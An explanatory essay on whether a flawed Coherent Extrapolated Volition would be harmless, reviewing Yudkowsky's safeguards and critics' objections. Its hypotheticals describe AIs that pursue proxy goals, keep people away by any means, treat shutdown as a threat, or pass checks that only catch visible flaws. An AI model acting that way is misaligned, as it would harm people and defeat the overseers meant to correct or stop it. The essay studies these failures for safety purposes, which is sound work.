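# Would an imperfect Coherent Extrapolated Volition at least be harmless?

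## The claim, and what "imperfect" and "harmless" can mean

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, a machine that far outperforms people at reasoning and planning. The machine would do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked which goal engineers should choose if they could make a superintelligence pursue it reliably. He distrusted every fixed list of moral principles, including his own, because the programmers might get the list wrong and everyone after them would have to live under it.

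Yudkowsky starts with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred said but doesn't help him, because Fred chose box A only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the wish behind it his volition. To find the volition, the helper considers what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

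The step from a person's decision to their volition is easy to miss in the two-box example, but it can be longer. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, reasoning and self-knowledge.

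CEV performs this extrapolation for everyone alive and looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among the extrapolated volitions that is not cancelled by strong disagreement. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a faint, confused preference in 60% of humanity can lose to a firm, clear one in 10%. Agreement also counts for less where people's wishes contradict themselves, which Yudkowsky calls "muddle", or where the extrapolation cannot predict what they would want, which he calls "spread". He later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the explanatory website Arbital. His example there is that nearly everyone would want not to become paperclips, but people may never agree on pizza toppings however much they reflect, so the AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. In a remark preserved on the discussion forum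 LessWrong, he similarly says that "coherent" specifies which parts of a volition the AI should act on and does not mean that the whole volition will be coherent.

The programmers write only the initial dynamic, the first procedure for working out humanity's extrapolated volition, which may then replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer. Yudkowsky now recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can aim an AI at a complicated target, and advises against it for anyone's first advanced AI.

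### Objectives, written and learned

Much of the argument about faulty AI uses the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. Yudkowsky uses one to explain what goes wrong with lists of commandments. Suppose that everything people care about in an outcome *x* were a sum of many parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The programmers think of ten parts and copy them roughly, so that the AI maximises V₁(x) + … + V₁₀(x). Two errors follow. V₁ does not quite match U₁, and U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ are missing altogether. The second error does more damage, because the AI will give up any amount of a missing part for a slight gain in a part it has. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that keeps people from harm at the cost of their liberty. (He adds that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so the formula is itself a little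 wrong.)

The sum of the V's is a proxy objective, meaning the one a system actually optimises rather than the one its designers meant. Value learning tries to do better by having the AI infer its objective from information about people. CEV is a very ambitious form of value learning, in which that information might include a complete readout of Fred's brain. Learning can fill in terms that no programmer would have thought of. But it can also produce another proxy, and people can't look through that one for missing terms because nobody wrote it down.

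### The claim, and three standards for judging it

The claim is that a faulty CEV system would do no harm by default. It would stop or do nothing, leaving people as they were. The claim is appealing because a machine built solely to do what people would want might be expected not to injure them by mistake.

Yudkowsky does not make this claim, and his 2004 paper contains no rule called "do no harm". He does require particular failures to be safe. For instance, if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". But the programmers have to build that safe stop, and the claim concerns cases where they have done some of their tasks badly, which may include this one. Yudkowsky also grants that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation failed to draw out what is good in people, and he looked to a check before launch to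 catch that.

"Harmless" can mean at least three things. The first is that humanity ends up no worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Thomas Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for somebody in a large population. The standard therefore has to apply to humanity as a whole, or no system could meet it. It also depends on what would have happened without the AI. In 2004, Yudkowsky expected careless builders to destroy humanity unless someone made a safe superintelligence first. Compared with that future, even a lethal AI would count as "no worse". "Harmless" keeps its ordinary meaning only if the alternative is a world that goes on roughly as it does now.

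The second standard requires only that humanity survive. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect every human life, prevent all distress and care nothing for liberty. Humanity survives there but is plainly worse off. The third standard requires only that the outcome not be worse than extinction. It is neither stricter nor looser than the second, so the three can't be ranked by how easy they are to pass. An AI that killed everyone quickly would fail the second standard but pass the third, while one that kept people alive in torment would pass the second but fail the third. Mathematical models of safe fallbacks need sharper definitions, but these are enough to classify the failures.

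### Four failures on one river

Suppose a village of a hundred people lies on a river that floods most springs. The villagers give an AI control of the sluices and banks and ask it to work out what they would want done. If they knew everything relevant, they would want smaller floods that still leave silt on the fields and let the fish through.

The procedure may find no answer. Half the village, if fully informed, would dam the river and half would leave it wild, and learning more would only make each side more certain. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and he forbids forcing an answer out of a procedure that has failed to give one. Arbital distinguishes between local and total disagreement. If the villagers split over the dam but all object to sewage in the wells, the AI should keep the wells clean and take no action on the dam. If the AI finds no agreement at all,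 even about poisoned water, the procedure is probably at fault and the builders should rethink it.

If the AI stops, the sluices stay as they were, the spring flood arrives as it always has, and the outcome meets all three standards. Even the farmer who loses a barn would have lost it anyway. This result requires that somebody has built a stop that works, and that the AI did not alter the river, say by draining a stretch to study it, before discovering that it had no answer.

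The procedure could also return a wrong answer with high confidence. Yudkowsky warns that calling something a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not make it one. Someone could give that name to a process that models Fred as a potted plant and reads his wishes off the waving leaves, and the process could still produce answers. More subtly, he notes that programmers may forbid the AI to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations become conscious, and that this ban could systematically bias the extrapolation. Such a bias need not show up as disagreement or doubt.

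In the village, the AI learns from council records, and people mention the river to the council mainly after floods. It concludes with 99% confidence that they want the river gone and diverts it into the next valley. The wells dry up and the crops fail, so the outcome fails the first standard. The villagers survive, and a dry valley is not worse than death. But they survive because they can move. If a superintelligence made the same mistake about the planet's water, people would have nowhere to go. The AI's confidence in its answer does not limit the harm, which depends on the particular mistake.

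The AI may also work out the right answer and pursue something else. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into a normative part (which values to give an AI) and a technical part. In this case, only the technical part has failed. The village's AI can describe the villagers' wishes perfectly, but its training rewarded steady readings on a gauge under the bridge, so it acts to keep those readings steady.

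A weak system like this would leave the sluices in odd positions until someone fixed it. A superintelligent one would have reason to set the channel in concrete and permanently keep everyone away from the gauge, by any means that worked. That outcome fails the first standard and very likely the second. It probably passes the third, since a machine indifferent to people has no reason to keep them alive and suffering. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is trained to make humans smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

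Partial success at value learning may not help much. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that has learned people's taste in colours and little else. The AI tries to fill the universe with blue paperclips because blue is its best guess at humanity's favourite colour. When humans try to shut it down, the shutdown counts as a threat to the paperclips under the AI's objective.

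People observing a CEV machine from outside may be unable to tell whether it reached the wrong answer or went wrong in pursuing its answer. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build such a machine and, for moral reasons, decline to look at its output before running it. Some unforeseen behaviour then turns their world into paperclips. He does not specify which part of the machine failed, and the outcome for the Greeks would have been the same either way.

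Finally, everything may work as designed, but the design may be bad. Cederborg, in comments on his post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, distinguishes this from what he calls "aiming failures". He gives the example of Bill, a well-meaning man who sincerely believes that an AI should maximise suffering. If Bill succeeds, the result is much worse than if he fails and gets a machine that makes little pictures of sad faces. Better engineering would make the worse result more likely.

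Nobody is likely to fund Bill, but Cederborg argues that respectable designs can share the same defect. Some voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it beats every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any AI that follows such a rule will then hurt the 49% as much as possible, however little the majority cares. In human politics, a majority with such a weak wish would drop it rather than risk a civil war, but a majority with a superintelligence on its side doesn't face that risk.

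Fifty-one villagers live upstream on the river and hold a faint grudge of this kind against the forty-nine who live downstream. The AI identifies the grudge and applies the rule correctly, so it floods the lower houses every spring and repairs them in between so that it can flood them again. A superintelligence would think of worse harms than floods. The village survives, so the outcome passes the second standard, but it fails the first and, for the forty-nine, may also fail the third.

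A defender of CEV can answer that the 2004 proposal is not a majority vote, and that the horror of forty-nine people should outweigh a faint wish in fifty-one. That is a fair reply to this case, but the designers must still choose how to weigh strong wishes against weak ones, and that choice can also go wrong. One candidate is a simulated parliament whose members bargain knowing that a random one of them becomes dictator if the talks fail. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this rule could let a small minority of spiteful people take control of the whole future.

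How much weight this last failure deserves is debatable. Yudkowsky thought it was the rarest, because a team can fail at choosing the goal only after succeeding at everything before it. Cederborg also expects it only from a capable and careful team, which he finds somewhat reassuring because such a team would probably listen to warnings. But he also claims, in *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, that nobody has a reliable way to tell a good target from one that would be far worse than extinction if achieved.

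Only a lack of agreement among the extrapolated wishes triggers the safe stop in the divided village. When the AI misreads the council records, it finds agreement, so it doesn't stop. When its actions serve the gauge, the answer it computed is coherent and even correct, and the fault is in a part of the machine that the stop doesn't check. When it carries out the upstream grudge, it doesn't stop because the design counts the result as a success. Engineers could therefore perfect the stop and test it on many divided villages without learning anything about these other cases. To claim that a faulty CEV is harmless in general, one needs a separate argument for each: that a system with a wrong answer would become uncertain of it, that a system with a wrong objective would still not harm people, and that a bad design would avoid the worst outcomes even when it works perfectly.

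## What the proposal's own documents say about failure

The stop that protected the divided village is one of several safeguards in the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to measure how uncertain its extrapolation was, to require more agreement for some actions than for others, and to shut itself down if humanity would prefer that. People would have an off switch until launch, and a judge might inspect the predicted result.

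The paper's safeguards cover only part of the danger. Yudkowsky lists three jobs for anyone who wants a safe superintelligence: keep its goal stable while it rewrites its own code, choose a good goal, and find a framework for goals that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He calls the framework the hard part. CEV is his proposal for the choice of goal, and he leaves the engineering out. An AI that works out the right answer and then pursues something else, like the AI that guarded its gauge, has an engineering fault, which most of these safeguards would not address. He expected such faults from careless builders, who would seldom get far enough to trap people in a badly designed paradise ("Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya"). The safeguards are for a team that has avoided those faults.

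### Measuring doubt

Yudkowsky called his measures of doubt ad hoc and expected to replace them. Besides spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), he proposed distance, the gap between a person and their extrapolated self. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

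All three reduce a volition's influence on the AI, but they weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that". Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

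This rule would reduce the harm from some wrong answers. If an error led the extrapolation to a bizarre conclusion, the conclusion would probably lie at a long distance, and the AI would need much more agreement before imposing it. But prevention can do harm too. If the same error made people's distant selves appear to abhor antibiotics, the AI could stop doctors from using them, and it would need less evidence to do so than to supply them. The AI also calculates distance with the same faulty model of people. In the village, the AI that misread the council records took draining the river for an ordinary wish that any villager would confirm, so it calculated a short distance and little doubt.

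Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decided that the rule should not be a fixed part of the design. He had noticed that he was describing two things at once, a procedure for asking humanity what should come next and a pleasant world to live in. A demand for wide agreement may suit the pleasant world, but it also makes the programmers' first attempt hard to replace. He therefore moved the rule to a set of optional "auxiliary dynamics", which the first procedure might include only if they did not obstruct rewriting that procedure. If the CEV is faulty, the rule makes the AI slower to act on a mistake but also slower to correct one. Without the rule, a strong enough majority can rewrite everything at once, and that majority may exist only in a faulty extrapolation.

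Yudkowsky did not withdraw the ban on guessing. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. In one example, he comes close to claiming that a faulty CEV would be harmless. If human brains made moral judgements through some power that silicon cannot imitate, the AI would find that it could not predict those judgements, and the attempt would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly".

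The AI can discover this fault by comparing its predictions with what people actually judge. It can't do this for the predictions that matter most. Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation as an estimate of what someone would think after, say, a year of reflection or fifty years of growing up, and nobody has lived those years yet. An AI could predict almost perfectly what Fred will think tomorrow and still be badly wrong about what he would think after fifty years, with no failed prediction to reveal the error.

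A stated margin of error has the same weakness. In Yudkowsky's example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. That figure covers only the uncertainty the model represents. If the ban on conscious simulations has biased the model, the true share could be 40% while the AI's confidence stays at 99%. We would need experiments to find out whether a trained system would detect such a gap in its knowledge.

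Even when a stop works and does no harm itself, trying again afterwards can raise the risk of launching a faulty machine, because the stop catches visible faults but not hidden ones. Yudkowsky would allow a few attempts, but he thought a team that needed more than three was incompetent. He later warned on Arbital that after a dozen tries the version that passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". Suppose, for illustration, that of every hundred definitions of CEV a team might write, ten are sound, sixty have faults that trigger the stop and thirty have faults that do not. A team that tries once has a 30% chance of launching a faulty machine. A team that keeps trying until a definition passes has a 75% chance, because thirty of the forty definitions that can pass are faulty.

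### The escape hatch

Yudkowsky wanted humanity's extrapolated volition to be able to overrule the programmers in case they chose the wrong goal. If people would not, on reflection, want the AI to carry out their extrapolated volitions, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down. He calls this an escape hatch and says it needs no special clause, because an AI that does what people would want will stop if they would want it to. The AI also looks ahead for unforeseen consequences and changes the rules now if people would predictably be horrified later.

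This safeguard against a bad design is why Yudkowsky says that programmers must try to be perfect but do not have to succeed. Their first procedure must still be able to answer very complex questions about people. If it is faulty, the AI will look for humanity's objections in a faulty extrapolation and may miss them. For example, a process that reads Fred's wishes off the leaves of a potted plant will not discover that Fred wants it to stop.

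The AI also has no separate record of humanity's wishes to consult. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the AI should regard its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than treat the collective volition as something external that it tries to satisfy. He wanted to avoid an AI that altered people to make their wishes easy to satisfy. But in this design the AI has no way to tell its own mistakes from humanity's decisions. "If the FAI works correctly," he wrote, launching it amounts to carrying out humanity's volition (FAI stands for Friendly AI, his term for a safe one).

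A partly faulty extrapolation might still open the hatch in extreme cases, because almost everyone objects strongly to dying and only a very poor model of humanity would miss that. Subtler harms are easier to miss. Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. Being the best by its own standard is therefore weak evidence that a procedure is right.

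The hatch can also stay shut when the extrapolation is accurate. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people care about niceness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or might rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%. The AI would find no objection strong enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility but refuses to put a bill of rights in the initial dynamic, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. When a questioner pressed him on this point, he admitted that CEV could do awful things, but added that a Last Judge would have to approve the result first.

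### Off switches and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky thinks adjusting a running CEV would amount to taking over the world, so the programmers may only stop it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They eventually make a last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. Until then, he writes, one can always say no, and humanity "will be no worse off than before". If the AI has not yet changed anything, this is correct and meets the standard that compares the outcome with a world in which nobody built the AI. After launch, the programmers have no special role and people must rely on the escape hatch.

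Even before launch, the comparison depends on what other builders are doing. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) asked how a CEV that gives up would prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. He pointed to well-funded competitors such as Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. He also thought the extrapolation was unlikely to converge, and concluded that the theory would have no real impact on the future. His objection partly supports the claim that CEV would be harmless, since a machine that never acts adds no danger of its own. But the existing danger would remain, which gives a frightened team a reason not to press the switch. Yudkowsky writes that it might be better to carry on with a disputed attempt than to give up and let humanity perish.

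Somebody also has to know when to use an off switch. The Last Judge is a person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome of CEV and decides only whether to proceed or stop. The judge cannot ask for changes, and so cannot steer the future towards their own taste.

Yudkowsky doubted whether the present should have even this much power over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Abolitionists might welcome the end of slavery, but he expects that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition was a mistake. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies the people who see it early, so a judge may stop an outcome that should go ahead. A judge who made that mistake would deprive humanity of a better future but leave its present situation unchanged.

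The opposite error is more dangerous. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, the AI lets infants follow their own extrapolated volitions, and they grow into "super-infants" instead of human beings. The judge sees grieving parents, reads a sophisticated moral defence of what happened to their children, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this outcome, but he admitted that if he made ten such predictions, he would get some wrong.

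The Last Judge is still the strongest of the 2004 safeguards, because a living person's values don't depend on the extrapolation. The judge would catch two cases that all of the AI's measures of doubt would miss. A judge who saw the village's dry wells would stop the AI, even though it was 99% confident that the villagers wanted the river gone. The judge would also reject a plan to flood the downstream houses every spring, although the design counts that plan as a success.

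The judge does depend on an accurate preview. Suppose the village's AI has worked out the right answer but will act to keep its gauge steady. A preview of the answer would show gentle floods and plenty of fish, and the judge would approve a future that the machine isn't going to produce. To catch this fault, the preview must show what the machine will actually do, and somebody other than the machine must be able to check that it does. Yudkowsky says only that a Last Judge is "nontrivial to set up safely". He was not sure the finished theory would require one.

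Inspecting the result also carries risks. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes Greeks who refused to look and whose world became paperclips, and others who looked, found a future without glorious deaths in battle and were tempted to overrule it. Looking would have saved the first group only if the fault was already visible in the output, and Yudkowsky says that the unforeseen behaviour appeared when a superintelligence ran the procedure. A simulated future might also contain material that manipulates the mind of anyone who sees it. His compromise is to have a volunteer look at the result in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. This prevents the programmers from steering the outcome, but it also hides the fault they must repair, and they may keep trying new versions until one passes.

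Some critics, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, thought the inspection should produce more information than a crude yes or no. Suppose that minds growing wiser tend to settle into one of a few very different outlooks, depending on each person's environment. CEV might then choose the outlook that most people would reach on average. Goertzel was not comfortable with that, but he saw no good alternative for a judge to impose. Dividing the universe among the outlooks, for instance, might displease people of every outlook.

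He suggested that humanity study the first extrapolation, run a second one on the people who had studied it, and continue until the results agreed for a few rounds. He offered this mainly for amusement, but it has an advantage, since billions of people can notice things that one judge would miss. But agreement between rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because a machine with a stable bias can make the same mistake every round. Publishing the results would also bring back the temptation to steer the outcome, which the single bit was meant to remove.

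### Judges that the machine has to extrapolate

In *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg criticises a different version of the judge, in which an extrapolated person holds the off switch. The AI has modelled this person as wiser and better informed, so they could understand a future that would baffle anyone alive today. But their values come from an extrapolation, which the programmers may also have got wrong.

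Some of his objections would also apply to an ordinary human judge. The switch might fail, or reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal is correct. Sensible people might also disable it after it has stopped several launches, because they reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is malfunctioning. They are most likely to do so if a rival team is about to launch something terrible.

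His main case is a failure that can happen even if the switch works. The designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is, so their procedure picks out something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The extrapolated result is intelligent enough to see the mistake. But it also knows that it did not originate in a human being, which makes it deeply uncomfortable about vetoing anything humans have started, so it approves the launch of an AI that will use enormous resources to hurt Steve. Steve would not have stopped the launch either, because he doesn't see what is wrong with the goal. The AI has no reason to object, because the same definitions determine what it is trying to do.

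The judge's scruple about humans is contrived and is no basis for estimating a probability, but it illustrates how one mistaken assumption about minds can spoil both the AI's goal and the judge meant to check it. Cederborg shows how a sensible-looking test could make this worse. Suppose the designers accept an extrapolated judge only if it approves of the procedure that created it. This test favours a mind like "Dave", who approves of any procedure that produces Dave, and rejects any judge who has understood what is wrong with the procedure. Yudkowsky sets a related requirement for CEV itself, that it be "consistent under reflection", so the same filter could operate in the main design.

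Cederborg accepts that the judge could protect people from faulty implementations and sometimes from bad goals, and he does not conclude that designers should leave the judge out. He compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who believes that it makes crashes harmless. He also compares the judge to brakes, which prevent crashes but may let a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash happens. Likewise, a judge who rejects every botched launch may help a team eventually succeed at a goal it should never have chosen.

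That argument is strongest against an extrapolated judge and much weaker against a living one, who needs no special wisdom to reject a preview full of torture. It shows that a Last Judge is not enough, but not that CEV would usually be safer without one, except where having a judge makes the designers careless.

Yudkowsky's later plan on Arbital also relies on extrapolated judges. He wanted an answer to the worry that 90% of people might be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves, but he did not want the programmers to inspect the future and be tempted to rewrite it. The plan runs as follows:

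1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth, the "Everyone-CEV".
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. This group votes yes or no on the Everyone-CEV, and the AI runs it if they approve.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power. The result is the "Fallback-CEV".
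4. The extrapolated contributors vote again, and the AI runs the Fallback-CEV if they approve.
5. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people rethink or turn to a course they agreed on beforehand.

The AI also limits what the extrapolated people can take into account. It removes the wider population's worries about the coming vote, so that the vote cannot influence the result in advance. It also removes any thought among the contributors that they might do better by waiting for the fallback or a redesign, because they are supposed to judge only whether a plan is too horrible to allow.

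This plan addresses the case of a bad design that works. It does not force the AI to run something, and it ends in a shutdown if both candidates fail. But the same machinery extrapolates both the population and the voters. If it misrepresents what people would want, it also misrepresents the contributors who vote on the result, and they may approve the result because of that shared error. A human judge would not share the error, but Yudkowsky gave up some of that independence to keep the programmers from looking at the result.

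The later vote gives another plan a chance to pass, rather than checking the same plan again. Suppose both candidates are bad and the contributors wrongly approve a bad plan one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that one of the plans gets through is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. With a single candidate and a shutdown after rejection, it would be 10%. The fallback is worth including only if discarding people's ruthlessness makes the new candidate much more likely to be good.

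### Why build a limited AI first

Yudkowsky advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, for several reasons. An AI with such an open-ended goal is harder to control than one with a limited task. The goal also refers to itself, because the AI must work out how people would want it to extrapolate them. Even a phrase as simple as "know more" involves difficult judgements about what counts as improving a person and what counts as changing them.

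Yudkowsky expects engineers to need several layers to handle such phrases. The bottom layer is a system that learns goals from people, the next is an AI that does what its users know they mean, and CEV runs on top of that. An error in a lower layer can therefore corrupt the instructions for the layers above, including the instruction to stop when in doubt. In his 2023 note on the flaw in the parliamentary version, he wrote that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

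He recommends first building a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs. It would perform some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger from other AI projects, and people would have agreed in advance to try CEV afterwards. A similar idea was already circulating on SL4 in December 2005. The message *Re: Passive AI* argued for an "Oracle", an AI that answers questions under simple constraints on how it may change the world. Its goal seemed easier to specify than that of remaking the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition.

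Yudkowsky recommends building a limited AI first because he does not expect a botched CEV to stop reliably. The advice would make little sense if a faulty CEV were harmless by default, since a team could build CEV straight away, watch it stop, correct the error and try again, at no greater risk than with a limited AI. The limited AI would also help with Hibbard's objection. If it has removed the danger from rival projects, a team that shuts down a doubtful CEV no longer leaves humanity exposed to them, and the team has less reason to override its judge.

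## Conceptual arguments: whether a system with nearly right values would spare us

Yudkowsky's advice to build a limited AI before CEV assumes that a small fault in CEV could do great damage. Others have argued that the nature of intelligence or of values would keep the damage small even if the engineers made mistakes. Nobody has built a CEV, so both sides have to reason about what one would be like.

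### Too confused to be powerful

Critics of AI often describe a machine that is asked to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore replied that a machine this confused about pleasure would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, and so would never become powerful enough to hurt anyone. If he is right, a CEV that badly misunderstood humanity would be too inept to impose its mistake.

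That may be true of some faults. If an AI uses the same faculty to interpret people's wishes and to plan its own actions, damage to that faculty will spoil both. But an AI could have separate machinery for the two tasks, and it would get much more reliable feedback on its plans than on its interpretations. If the village's AI miscalculates the strength of a river bank, the bank collapses and the AI learns from it, but no such event reveals a mistake about what the villagers would want after fifty years of reflection. The AI can therefore become excellent at engineering, which is all it needs to divert the river, while its extrapolation stays poor.

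Yudkowsky thought that people could wipe out humanity by trying AI designs until a few worked, even if they didn't understand why. He thought faster computers would make this easier but would not help make an AI safe.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defended a more careful version of Loosemore's view in a discussion that MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky's institute, published as a transcript. Yudkowsky had worried about systems that simply repeat whatever policy succeeded in the last ten thousand trials. Steinhardt said that a system with no check on its own robustness might be unfriendly but also wouldn't function. Yudkowsky replied, "I want to believe that, but the problem is that human brains work." He argued that evolution kept whatever worked, and the resulting brains break all the time. Steinhardt thought brains were sturdier, because no single small part makes the decisions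 and the rest keeps working if one part is lost. Yudkowsky agreed that brains cope well with the kinds of circumstances they evolved in, and with some others by luck.

Steinhardt gives a good reason to expect crude systems to fail early. But a robust system can still have the wrong goal, and it is the kind that would pass its builders' tests.

### Knowing what people meant

Loosemore also argued that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by "pleasure" better than they do themselves. It would see that the drip was a mistake, and he expected a well-designed superintelligence to act on that.

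Loosemore pictured an AI that checks every plan against an enormous number of weak constraints, meaning facts and norms that each carry some weight but aren't decisive alone. Human vision similarly combines a thousand clues in a scene into one interpretation, and we notice at once when a clue clashes badly with the rest. For such an AI to approve the forced sterilisation of humanity, he argued, thousands of constraints would have to fail independently and at the same time.

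The weak point is the assumption that the constraints fail independently. Suppose a plan violates a thousand constraints, and each has a one in ten chance of failing to detect the violation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But if there is a 1% chance of a single mistake that makes all thousand fail, the chance of total failure is at least 1%. In a CEV, the same extrapolation would supply every constraint that concerned people's wishes, so shared mistakes are the main worry. Designers of a vision system can also usually check its output against what was in the scene, but they have no comparable check for ethics.

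The best-known reply to Loosemore is that the AI may know what we meant and not care. Greater intelligence gives it a more accurate picture of the world, including our wishes. But its utility function determines how it uses that knowledge, and the programmers wrote that function when the AI was much less capable. Similarly, we know that natural selection shaped sexual desire because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway.

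Programmers might try to avoid the problem by adding the instruction, "When you are clever enough to understand what we really meant, do that instead." But they have to write it before there is a superintelligence to help them, and in terms that the young AI can follow. They must therefore specify signs by which it will recognise what they really meant. If those signs are slightly wrong, the mature AI may understand the error perfectly and still follow the signs.

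This reply clearly applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, but less obviously to CEV, whose goal is to do what people would want. Evidence that people would hate a CEV's plan seems to be exactly the information it needs to pursue that goal.

Whether the AI uses the information depends on how the programmers defined its goal. Suppose one village AI treats the council records as evidence of what the villagers want. When they shout that their wells are dry, it has better evidence and gives them back their river. A second AI defines the villagers' wishes as the result of a certain calculation on the council records. It may understand exactly how the villagers feel when they shout, but the calculation gives the same result, so it leaves the river where it is. Programmers who intend the first design could easily write the second by mistake.

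Yudkowsky wanted the AI's central question to be one of "simple fact", which it could answer better as it learned more about people. Loosemore is right to the extent that such a CEV would correct many of its false beliefs about humanity. But if the question itself were badly chosen, more evidence would only help the AI answer that same question more accurately.

In the discussion MIRI published, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said that an AI with an imperfect vision system could probably understand the system's limits and build a better one. Yudkowsky was content to put an ordinary statistical vision system inside a safe AI, as long as the vision system did not make policy decisions. An AI with almost any goal benefits from accurate vision, so it has a reason to improve a flawed vision system, but it usually has no such reason to replace its goal.

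### One drive missing out of 245

An AI that gets most of our values right may not need to correct the rest. The world it creates might be slightly worse than the ideal and still very good. That depends on how the parts of value combine.

In the 2004 paper's formula, 245 human drives, U₁ to U₂₄₅, add up to the value of an outcome. Suppose that every drive matters equally and scores between 0 (completely neglected) and 1 (completely satisfied). If an AI satisfies 244 of them and neglects one, the outcome keeps 244/245 of the possible value and loses 1/245, or about 0.4%. Now suppose that the scores multiply instead:

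U(x) = U₁(x) × U₂(x) × … × U₂₄₅(x)

One zero makes the whole product zero, so the same omission loses everything. The two formulas also disagree about small errors in every drive:

| What the AI achieves | Value kept if drives add | Value kept if drives multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 244 drives fully, one not at all | 99.6% | 0% |
| 10 drives fully, 235 not at all | 4.1% | 0% |
| All 245 drives at 99% | 99% | 8.5% |
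| All 245 drives at 99.9% | 99.9% | 78% |

The second row is Yudkowsky's own example, and addition does not help much there. Addition helps only if the AI has missed very little and a neglected drive cannot score below zero. If one of the drives is freedom from pain, an AI that neglects it could push that drive's score far enough below zero to cancel out everything else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, favour something closer to multiplication for judging the very best futures. In their view, people will have to get many things right, and a serious mistake about any one could lose most of the possible value. *No Easy Eutopia* therefore treats mostly-great futures as rare, even among those that score well on average. The third row of the table shows the same pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it rates many different futures as close to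 the best, and "fussy" if it rates few that way. They found it surprisingly hard to specify a plausible easygoing view.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes the more extreme claim that a future shaped by a goal system "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless that system inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He has compared getting most human values right to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to him. In another example, aliens who share almost all human values but are much less prone to boredom might devote most of their computing power to replaying a single wonderful experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time.

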